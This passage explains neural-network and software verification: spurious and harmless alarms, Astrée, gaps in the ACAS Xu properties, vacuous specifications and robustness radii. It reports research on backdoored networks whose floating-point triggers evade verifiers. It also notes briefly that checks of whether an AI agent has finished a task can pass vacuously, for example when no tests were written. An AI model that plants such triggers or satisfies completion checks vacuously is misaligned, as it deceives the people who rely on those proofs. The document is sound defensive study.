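The verifier's imprecision accounts for at most the gap between the outer figures, because part of that gap may be real violations that the attack missed.

Qin and colleagues measured this gap for three specifications, each of which had to hold for every small change to a test input. The specifications were not linear, so the verifier relaxed them as well as the network.

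- A classifier of small photographs had to avoid mistakes between unrelated classes, such as an animal and a vehicle. The gap stayed below 0.9 percentage points up to a radius of 6/255.
- A system that adds two handwritten digits had to keep its expected error to at most 1. The gap was below 1.5 points up to a radius of 2/255, but about 13 points at 6/255. Qin and colleagues suspect that the relaxation is poor for products of probabilities, which this specification contains.
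- A learned model of a damped pendulum had to predict that the pendulum never gains energy.

The pendulum's state consists of only three numbers, so Qin and colleagues could replace the attack with a search over a fine grid of 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, the search found no violation for 73.98% of the test inputs, and the verifier proved the specification for 70.00%. Of the 30% of inputs on which the verifier failed, 26% had real violations and only about 4% were spurious failures, both measured as shares of all test inputs. At a radius of 0.06, the gap between the search and the verifier grew to about 22 percentage points. The verifier was roughly ten times faster than the search.

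These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because Qin and colleagues took them only from the models they had trained more heavily to satisfy the specifications. Ordinary networks may show larger gaps. Still, in two of the three experiments, a larger radius made the verifier much less precise, so an engineer who raises the radius should expect more spurious alarms as well as more real ones.

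Branch and bound has since closed much of this gap, but many problems still exceed the time limit. Ren and colleagues gave each tool 1,000 seconds for each of 500 robustness problems on five networks. Their results add up to the following totals:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 129 |
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 172 |
| BMiner (faster version) | 373 | 12 | 115 |

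Other tools resolved some of the 129 problems that α,β-CROWN left undecided. Oliva found 44 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 7, so at least 37 of the 129 contain a real violation. BMiner proved nine more problems than α,β-CROWN, so at least nine of the 129 have no violation. An "unknown" result is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and dismissing all 129 as spurious would have been wrong in more than a quarter of the cases.

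More precise verifiers prove more cases without any change to the network or the specification. BMiner's extra proofs are one example, and researchers who verified language classifiers also proved a larger share of cases when they switched to a more precise tool.

### Why harmless counterexamples remain

A spurious counterexample is in B′, the verifier's approximation, but not in B, the set of the system's actual behaviors. Refinement shrinks B′ while keeping all of B inside it, so refinement can eventually exclude any spurious counterexample.

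A harmless counterexample lies in B (what the system can do) and R (what the requirement permits), but outside S (what the specification permits). Every sound approximation contains B, so refinement cannot exclude the counterexample. Branch and bound and counterexample-guided refinement both stop and report a violation as soon as replay reproduces the behaviour. Neither procedure refers to R, so someone has to compare the behaviour with the requirement, then either accept the behaviour or rewrite the specification.

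Qin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's vision system, which is allowed to mistake a dog for a cat but not a tree for another car. Ordinary local robustness forbids both mistakes, so even a perfect verifier would raise an alarm about the dog. Their specification for photographs instead limits the expected distance in meaning between the predicted and the correct class, with the limit set so that different vehicles count as similar, as do different animals. This removes the dog-and-cat alarms by changing the specification, which is an improvement only if the requirement tolerates those mistakes. For a user who needs to tell trucks from aeroplanes, the new specification would be loose.

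For conventional software, even telling spurious alarms from real ones can be hard, because analysers often report only a line of code and a range of possible values. Without an input to replay, users have to find another way to check whether the program can fail there.

### Astrée and flight-control software

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée, a static analyser for C programs, in 2001. It looks for run-time errors such as division by zero and numbers too large for their variables. It is sound, but it can raise spurious alarms. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2007, first presented in 2003), Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues describe how they reduced the number of these alarms on a 132,000-line control program.

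They had to identify the spurious alarms before they could remove them, so they chose a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error and assumed that in principle every alarm was due to imprecision. The program's record made this assumption reasonable, though it did not prove it. They then traced a few alarms backwards through the program to find where the analysis had lost information, improved the analyser, and ran it again. A single improvement often removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms, because one loss of information can set off alarms in all the code that follows.

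Their starting version used intervals and a method for bounding counters by the time the program had been running. It raised 1,200 false alarms. After the improvements, 11 remained, and only 3 on some versions of the program. The main additions were new *abstract domains*, which are kinds of fact that the analyser can record:

- *Octagons* record limits on the sum or difference of two variables, which separate intervals cannot express.
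- *Decision trees* connect true-or-false variables to numbers. A program may store whether X is 0 in a variable B, and later divide by X only if B is false. An analyser that treats B and X separately raises a false alarm about division by zero.
- *Ellipsoids* describe digital filters, which smooth a signal by computing each new value from the two before it.

The filters show why some alarms need a new kind of fact rather than more cases. A filter repeatedly replaces the pair (X, Y) with (aX − bY + t, X), where a and b are constants and t is an input of limited size. The values stay bounded, but the other domains could find no bound, so the analyser had to assume that X and Y could be anything. Blanchet and colleagues proved that if 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, every pair satisfying

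X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k

leads to another pair that satisfies it, provided k is large enough for the size of t. The condition describes an ellipse. Once the analyser knows that the values never leave the ellipse, it can read off a limit for X. Blanchet and colleagues found this shape by studying the program, and argued that automatic refinement would have struggled to discover it.

They also made Astrée simplify formulas before evaluating them. If X lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives X − 0.2X a range of −0.2 to 1, because it treats the two uses of X as unrelated. The toy network's spurious alarm had the same cause. Astrée rewrites X − 0.2X as 0.8X and gets the correct range, 0 to 0.8.

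Blanchet and colleagues do not give a separate alarm count for each addition, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Greater precision also made the analysis slower. When they let decision trees relate up to 36 true-or-false variables at a time, it became very slow, so they settled on a maximum of three. On the main program, Astrée built octagons for 2,600 groups of variables, but only 400 improved the result. Reusing just those 400 groups in later runs cut the analysis from 100 minutes to 40.

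In November 2003, Astrée proved the absence of run-time errors in the Airbus A340's 132,000-line primary flight-control software with no false alarms, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations, according to the same page. Even a rate of 1% would leave 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations that could fail.

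Astrée is this precise only on the type of program it was designed for. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2009), in *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?*, acknowledge that it will raise false alarms on infinitely many other programs. They say that such analyses lose precision mainly by merging cases, as when a single interval has to cover two separate ranges. Astrée can keep selected cases separate, much as branch and bound does for networks, but it ran out of memory on one small test program when set to keep all of them separate.

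In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas tested whether users could do the final tuning themselves. Their first run on a control program of about 200,000 lines produced 467 alarms. Adjusting general settings reduced this to 327. Many of the remaining alarms came from a widely used function that divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries in a table. In the case they examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, so the program could not divide by zero there. But Astrée analysed all positions in the table together and did not use the fact that the two entries were neighbours. The engineers added an instruction to analyse each position separately, and the total fell to 11. They eventually removed every false alarm.

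One of the last 11 was a true alarm. The program stored the number 3,090,427,953 in a variable whose largest possible value is 2,147,483,647. The C standard leaves the result of this conversion to each compiler. Astrée had computed the number exactly, so there was no imprecision to remove. Souyris and Delmas note that most compilers can deal with such a conversion. With one of those compilers, the alarm would be harmless if the program behaves as its programmers intended, because the specification is then stricter than the requirement. They suggested rewriting the constant in the program.

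## How do violations escape a verifier that reports success?

People usually stop looking for violations after a "verified" result, so a remaining violation can stay hidden until the system is in use. A false alarm wastes time, but someone examines it.

Leaving aside bugs in the verifier, a violation can escape at either end of the chain B ⊆ B′ ⊆ S ⊆ R. The specification may permit something the requirement forbids (S ⊆ R fails), or the real system may do something the verifier's model leaves out (B ⊆ B′ fails).

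| What goes wrong | Inclusion that fails | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| The input condition leaves out inputs that occur in use | S ⊆ R | Specification |
| The output condition permits harmful outputs | S ⊆ R | Specification |
| No input meets the input condition | S ⊆ R, or B ⊆ B′ if the model wrongly rules the inputs out | Specification or system model |
| Every component meets its specification, but the whole system fails | S ⊆ R | Specification |
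| The model assumes perfect sensors or instant reactions | B ⊆ B′ | System model |
| The deployed system rounds numbers differently | B ⊆ B′ | System model |
| The tool skips parts of the program | B ⊆ B′ | System model, by the toolmaker's choice |

### What the ten ACAS Xu properties leave open

The 45 ACAS Xu networks take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network receives the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses which network to use from its previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

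The ten standard properties appear in *Reluplex* (2017), a paper that introduced a verifier of the same name.

| Property | Situation | What the network must do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score "clear of conflict" at 1,500 or less | Proved on 41 networks, undecided on 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Not rank "clear of conflict" worst | Proved on 1, violated on 35 |
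| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead, approaching | Not advise "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 |
| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Not advise "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advise "strong right" | Proved on 1 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Advise "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Not advise a strong turn | Undecided on 1 |
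| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | Advise "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated on 1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right" | Advise "strong left" | Proved on 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Advise "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 |

The 35 violations of property 2 were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers later accepted this behaviour. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the lookup table it was meant to reproduce.

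Some of the proved properties allow bad advice. Property 1 caps the score of "clear of conflict", but the network can still advise a needless turn if the turn scores lower. Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" but allows any turn, including one towards the intruder.

The input conditions also leave large gaps. Properties 5 to 10 each apply to a single network, and together they apply to only five of the 45. For the other 40 networks, no property covers an intruder between 1,800 and 55,947 feet away, a gap of almost nine-tenths of the system's 60,760-foot range.

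The properties also cover some situations in which it is already too late to turn. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Property 3 applies when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If they are at the same altitude, no advisory can prevent a near mid-air collision. Property 5 covers aircraft 250 to 400 feet apart at the same altitude, which is already a near mid-air collision.

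None of the ten properties mentions collisions. The tutorial for CAISAR, a verification platform, suggests that users may want to guarantee that the system never gives an advisory that may result in one. But whether an advisory leads to a collision depends on how both aircraft move afterwards, which a condition on one run of one network cannot express. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore call the properties "sanity checks".

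### Collisions in the closed loop

To check for collisions, a verifier has to analyse the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and so changes the network's next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this under generous assumptions. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory at once. Their method works backwards from collisions:

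1. Divide all the near-collision states into small cells. The first attempt used 1,267,200.
2. For each cell, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to points on a grid, run the network at each point, and keep the points where it gives the advisory that leads into the cell.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which clears the cell, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In that case the system was active for the whole encounter and did not prevent the collision.

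The search usually found such an encounter in under a minute. The encounters still ended in near collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks, without the rounding. In one of them, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back and causes a collision.

In another encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wraps from −π to π. These two numbers describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input scale. Bak and Tran suspect this jump caused the collision. A local robustness check would probably have missed it, because a small neighbourhood of −π does not contain π.

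The earlier proofs are still correct. Property 3 holds on all 42 networks for which *Reluplex* reports a proof, but the system built from those networks still lets aircraft collide. The ten properties specify collision avoidance inaccurately, since property 2 forbids acceptable advice and the ten together permit advice that ends in a collision.

Simulation did not reveal the full range of speeds at which near collisions can occur. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters at equal altitude and another 150 million in which the altitudes converged. The equal-altitude runs produced about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million encounters, and the others produced 0.07. No aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second had a near collision in simulation, but the backward search found near collisions at 882 and 964 feet per second. Someone relying on the simulations might have concluded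 that faster aircraft were safe.

When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they obtained a proof of safety that took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. However, the proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs to the grid, and they point out that the original system could still be unsafe. The proof would apply to the aircraft if engineers installed the same rounding step in it.

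Closed-loop proofs also depend on assumptions about pilots, sensors and other aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer verified two simplified systems of their own, one that advises climbing or descending and one that advises turns. They computed an over-approximation of the states the aircraft could reach, and it contained no near collisions. They then relaxed the assumptions one at a time.

- *Acceleration.* The proof for the climbing system survived if the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6.
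- *Pilot delay.* With a delay of three seconds, near collisions became reachable. Suppose the intruder is just above and the system advises descending, but the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. Once the aircraft has passed above the intruder, the system may reverse its advice, and the pilot is again out of step. Preventing repeated reversals restored the proof.
- *Sensor error.* The turning system could no longer be proved safe when its position measurements could be wrong by up to 5%.
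- *Speed.* The proof for the turning system assumed that the aircraft flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. It failed when the speeds were equal.

Because the method over-approximates, some of these failures may be spurious. Still, if real pilots took three seconds to react, anyone who relied on the original proof would have had a false model. A better specification repairs the S ⊆ R link in the chain, but a specification about collisions needs a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, so B ⊆ B′ rests on more assumptions.

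### Vacuous specifications

A specification is *vacuous* if it holds for a reason unrelated to the behaviour it is supposed to constrain. In the simplest case, no input meets its input condition. Suppose an engineer writes property 3 with the intruder's heading in degrees, as "at least 178", while the network's input is in radians and never exceeds 3.15. No input satisfies both limits, so the verifier finds no violation and reports "verified" for any network, including one that always advises "clear of conflict".

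An input condition that no input satisfies is easy to detect. The engineer can keep the input condition and replace the output condition with one that no output can meet. If a sound verifier still reports "verified", the input condition is empty. This test does not detect an input region that contains points but few realistic inputs.

Long specifications make such slips harder to see. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe a robustness specification that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in the version of VNN-LIB they examined.

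A specification can be vacuous in only some of its parts. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives an example that requires that, at some moment in the next ten seconds, either the speed is above 100 or it exceeds 80 within a further ten seconds. The first condition has no effect, because any speed above 100 is also above 80. A checker can find such redundant parts by replacing each part with "false" and testing whether the specification still means the same.

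In the 1990s, researchers at IBM observed that about a fifth of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checks have since become a standard step in commercial model checkers, tools that explore the possible states of a design.

Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, trace vacuous passes to the model and its environment as well as to the specified properties. For example, a rule about what a controller does after a sensor fails will pass vacuously if the model contains no sensor failures. Some vacuous passes are harmless, as when a rule concerns a feature that one version of a chip lacks. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, note that engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem, and that some detection methods make them wait a long time for results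 they don't need.

*Bounded Loops* describes the same fault in the checks that developers write by hand to decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. For instance, a rule that every test must pass holds even if the agent wrote no tests. These checks have no equivalent of the model checker's vacuity test, so the fault goes unnoticed.

### Deployed arithmetic

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but hardware uses floating-point numbers. These keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Computing (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ therefore gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1.

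Szász and colleagues used this effect to build networks that pass verification but misbehave in deployment. They took a handwritten-digit classifier and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The result depends on the number format or the order of addition, neither of which is part of the network's mathematical definition. If the result matches the trigger, extra units change the classifier's answer. The modified networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly when the trigger was inactive, but only 0.11% when it was active.

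One trigger responded to the number format and three to the order of addition. Szász and colleagues tested those three in eight environments, which differed in software, processor and the number of images processed at once. In one environment, a network that worked normally on batches of ten images failed on almost every image when it processed them one at a time.

They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. The verifiers included β-CROWN, an earlier component of the competition winner α,β-CROWN.

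| Trigger | Environments in which it was active | Verifier configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | The format it was designed for | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder trigger to luck, because those methods aren't guaranteed to cover every order of addition. The hardest trigger never fired in the environments tested, so it shows a gap in the proofs, not an observed failure.

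These networks require a malicious designer, but ordinary networks are vulnerable too, though less dramatically. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, using image classifiers they had not tampered with. They darkened a photograph until the verifier could only just prove robustness, found the nearby image that came closest to being misclassified, and randomly changed its pixels by about 0.0000002 until the real program misclassified it. They had to find different images for each implementation of the network. Accidental failures of this sort should be rare because they require an input extremely close to the boundary, but an attacker can search for such an input.

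Both attacks exploit the system model. The verifier's own arithmetic can also be wrong. Reluplex, too, computed in floating point, and the Reluplex paper acknowledges that the tool's safeguards did not guarantee soundness.

Competitions catch only some of these errors. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers rerun each reported counterexample in a standard program, but generally do not know the true answer in advance. A wrong "verified" result is therefore detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and tools that make the same idealisation may all miss the same violation.

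Szász and colleagues offer no finished remedy, but they expect a sound verifier to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a fixed order of operations, and to follow that order and its rounding rules exactly. Fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, is another option. Verification is also harder because ONNX, the standard file format for networks, has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations, in a single sentence.

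### Deliberate unsoundness

Developers of conventional static analysers often leave gaps in the system model on purpose. In JavaScript, for example, the command eval runs text as program code. Suppose a program sets a speed limit to 50, runs eval on some text, and passes the limit to a motor that must never exceed 60. A sound analyser without access to the text has to allow for it changing the limit to any value, so it raises an alarm. Many analysers instead treat eval as doing nothing, so they raise no alarm and miss the violation if the text sets the limit to 90.

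*In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term *soundy* for analysers that over-approximate most of a language but deliberately under-approximate a few features that experts know to be difficult. One such feature is reflection in Java, which lets a running program choose which code to execute by looking up a name. Livshits and colleagues knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that avoided such choices.

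Their defence is that assuming a difficult feature could do anything usually destroys the analyser's precision. The results then become so large that the analysis may be too slow to finish. Many users don't need a guarantee anyway. A programmer who wants to find bugs or navigate a large program benefits from a tool that is right most of the time.

Users may not know which language features a tool skipped. Researchers often mention these features only in passing, even though they are common. Few large JavaScript programs, for example, avoid eval altogether. *In Defense of Soundiness* points out that an analysis of a large program such as the Eclipse development environment will probably omit most of the code if it ignores reflection. A report of no alarms then covers only a small part of the program. Livshits and colleagues ask researchers to state which features their tools handle unsoundly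 and to compare the results with what programs do when they run.

Some tools mark the gaps in their own analysis. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (2017) introduced SOLAR, an analyser that identifies which uses of reflection it has resolved unsoundly or imprecisely. Engineers can then focus their testing on those places.

Skipping some program features is acceptable in a bug finder but not in a proof of safety. Chapman's *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software* quotes the avionics standard DO-333, which accepts a method as formal analysis only if it is sound. A soundy tool fails that requirement on any program that uses the features it skips.

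### Why static analysers miss bugs

Deliberate choices explain only part of what analysers miss. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined 350 errors that developers had confirmed and fixed in three popular Java tools, PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube. In 80 cases the tool had missed a flaw, and in 270 it had raised a false alarm. The causes below cover both types of error, because the study does not separate causes by type.

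| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's code overlooked particular cases | 125 | 35.7% |
| The tool did not handle a language feature or library | 101 | 28.9% |
| The underlying analysis was wrong or too limited | 51 | 14.6% |
| The tool misread its internal representation of the program | 24 | 6.9% |
| The written rule was itself flawed | 21 | 6.0% |
| General programming errors | 11 | 3.1% |
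| The code did not match the written rule | 9 | 2.6% |
| Other | 8 | 2.3% |

Many violations escape because of mundane errors in the tool, which make its representation of the program inaccurate. One PMD rule detected a constant written as 42 but not as (42). Another flagged the condition a > 8 but not a > 3 + 5. A third found a flaw in an ordinary class but missed the same flaw in a class nested inside it.

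Flawed specifications look rare in the table partly because Cui and colleagues counted a case only if the tool departed from what one of its rules was meant to do, so a bug that no rule covers does not appear. They cite a study that started from known bugs instead, in which static analysers found only 4.5% of the defects that had occurred in real projects. Such studies attribute most misses to defects that no rule targets or that are specific to one application. In those cases the analyser can work perfectly and still report nothing, because its rules are a loose specification of "no bugs".

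The ratio of 270 false alarms to 80 missed flaws probably also understates the misses, since users see false alarms but have no reason to report a warning that never appeared. Cui and colleagues used their findings to design an automated test for new errors, and 12 of the 14 errors it found were missed flaws.

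## When does a proof certify a wrong answer?

Suppose a classifier receives the brightness of a lamp as a number from 0 to 1, and should answer "off" below 0.5 and "on" from 0.5 upwards. An engineer checks local robustness around a brightness of 0.3, where the correct answer is "off". With a radius of 0.1, the classifier must answer "off" from 0.2 to 0.4, which is correct throughout. With a radius of 0.3, it must answer "off" from 0 to 0.6, which is wrong from 0.5 upwards.

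A classifier that makes no mistakes fails the second check. The verifier might return 0.55 as a harmless counterexample, since "on" is the right answer there. A classifier that switches to "on" only at 0.65 passes, and the proof guarantees that it answers wrongly on every input from 0.5 to 0.6.

Increasing the radius never makes the specification strict relative to the requirement, even though a larger radius looks more conservative. At a radius of 0.1, the specification is loose because it allows any answer outside the range from 0.2 to 0.4. At 0.3, it is mismatched because it forbids the correct answer at 0.55 and still allows a wrong one at 0.9.

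### The smallest label-changing perturbation

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the distance at which this problem begins. Write O(x) for the label that people would give to an input x, or ⊥ if they recognise no class in it. For an input x with correct label y,

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

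This is the size of the smallest change Δ that turns x into an example of another class. For the lamp at 0.3, it is 0.2. Changes that only make an image unrecognisable do not count, because the image then has no correct class.

If the radius reaches ε*(x), a classifier that passes the check must make an error. But nobody can calculate ε*(x) without a formula for human judgement. Finding one altered image that people relabel establishes an upper bound on ε*(x), but inspecting more images never establishes a lower bound.

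A classifier can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the correct label stays the same, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the correct label changes. A robustness check detects only excessive sensitivity. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, describes the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same answer and is therefore perfectly robust at any radius.

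### Why no radius prevents both failures

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with human judgement if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. If the distance is misaligned at x, some input x₁ has the same label as x but is at least as far away as x₂, the nearest input with a different label. The distance to x₂ is ε*(x), which leaves two options:

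- If the radius is smaller than ε*(x), the check does not cover x₁, so a classifier can pass and still misclassify x₁.
- If the radius is ε*(x) or more, the check covers x₂, so a classifier can pass only by misclassifying x₂.

Ordinary measures of distance between images correspond poorly to which changes should affect a model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then spread random noise of the same total size over the original. The pineapple should change the answer, but the noise is imperceptible and should not. Both altered images are equally far from the original, so any radius around it includes both or neither.

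A better distance would help, but a perfectly aligned one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because each can be used to build the other. With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, the example nearest to any input is always from that input's own class, so giving the input that example's label is always correct. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance if we set the distance between two inputs to 0 when the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

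Anyone who could write the exact specification in this form would no longer need the neural network. The lemma does not rule out better distances than today's, or radii kept below ε*(x), which leave some harmless variations unchecked.

### Certified errors on handwritten digits

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this happens to real classifiers. They used MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved robustness at large radii. For each of 100 test images, a program shifted, rotated, sheared and resized training images of other digits to find a close match. It then made the test image look more like the match without changing any pixel's brightness by more than a set amount on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor that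 enforced the same limit.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

| Largest change to any pixel | Label changed, automatic examples | Label changed, hand-made examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The people agreed almost perfectly on the unaltered digits, so careless labelling does not explain these figures. The hand-made examples show that the program missed many possible label changes, so its 37% understates how often a change of 0.4 can alter a label.

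The researchers ran a classifier from 2019 on the altered images. Its designers had proved that for 87% of the test images, it gives the label recorded in the dataset to every variation within a radius of 0.4. On the automatic examples it still gave the original label 96% of the time, but it agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made examples it agreed with people on 12%. A classifier that kept the old label whenever people changed theirs would produce about the same figures. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the 2019 proof is mathematically correct. The inclusion S ⊆ R fails because the specification permits answers that people consider wrong.

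Optimising classifiers for the robustness specification moved them away from the requirement. The researchers trained a series of classifiers to resist changes of increasing size, and the larger the changes a classifier could resist, the less often it agreed with people on the relabelled digits. An ordinary classifier agreed with people on 33% of the images relabelled at 0.3, while one trained to resist changes of 0.3 agreed on none. These two percentages come from only about 20 images, but the same pattern appeared at 0.4 and with other kinds of change.

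Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple way for a proof to certify a wrong answer. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white is very robust, because few small changes push a pixel across the halfway point. But an image that people read as a 1 and one they read as a 4 can become identical after rounding, so the classifier gives both the same label.

Ordinary tests do not expose the problem, because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, and few resemble the altered ones. A classifier can therefore score well by using features that people would not rely on. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4. Rotating and shifting the digits during training improved agreement with people, but classifiers trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary one.

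### The class-separation reply

A radius of 0.4 is nearly half the brightness scale, and researchers use much smaller radii for photographs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart images of different classes are in four datasets, using the largest difference in any pixel as the distance.

| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
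|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every dataset the distance is at least three times the usual radius. Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. Their classifier picks the class with the nearest member. An input within r of a member of its own class is still at least r from every other class, so the answer does not change.

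This shows that a classifier can satisfy the specification at every image in the dataset, even though the specification may be wrong between those images. Suppose the lamp dataset contains only a lamp at 0.3, labelled "off", and one at 1.0, labelled "on". They are 0.7 apart, so the theorem guarantees that an accurate classifier exists that is robust at any radius up to 0.35. The nearest-example classifier switches from "off" to "on" halfway between them, at 0.65, so it wrongly labels lamps from 0.5 up to 0.65 as "off".

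The same thing happens on MNIST. Half the distance between the closest classes is about 0.37, so a radius of 0.3 is within the theorem's limit. Yet changes of 0.3 altered the labels of 21% to 26% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues tried.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the separation between classes only for images in datasets. They also argue that close pairs from different classes are too rare to appear in test sets, which supports their conclusion that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on these datasets. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), however, treats the separation as a minimum distance between real-world objects of different classes. The measurements cannot support that, because an attacker can create images that no dataset contains.

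Separation also does not account for distances within a class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to other images of its own class.

Distances between existing photographs reveal little about ε*(x), as a later experiment shows. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust networks to design changes to photographs of animals and asked people to choose among nine categories. The largest changes tested were still well below the typical distance between two photographs, but about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Random changes of that size do not affect people's answers. However, the designed changes were ten times as large as those commonly used to train such networks, so the experiment does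 not show that the usual radii are too large.

### Label changes at the usual radius

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the reply directly, at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. They trained a network that resisted a strong set of attacks on 73.71% of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of the other 2,629 images.

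The researchers judged that 727 of these images, or 28%, no longer fitted their original label. For about 280 of the 727 (39%), most of the people made the same mistake as the network, which suggests that the label had changed within the usual radius. These images make up just under 3% of the test set. The rest were ambiguous, so they do not count as label changes in the sense of ε*(x).

These numbers are rough. Only three people labelled the images, all from the research team, and they misread some of the original photographs too, although their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions. On the other hand, the attack was designed to fool the network, and a search designed to fool people might have found more label changes, including among the 7,371 images that nobody checked.

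The reply therefore holds for most CIFAR-10 images but not all. At 8/255, most counterexamples are real failures, but more than a quarter are harmless or unclear. If a future network kept the original label on the 280 or so images, a verifier could certify those errors, which would raise the network's robustness score.

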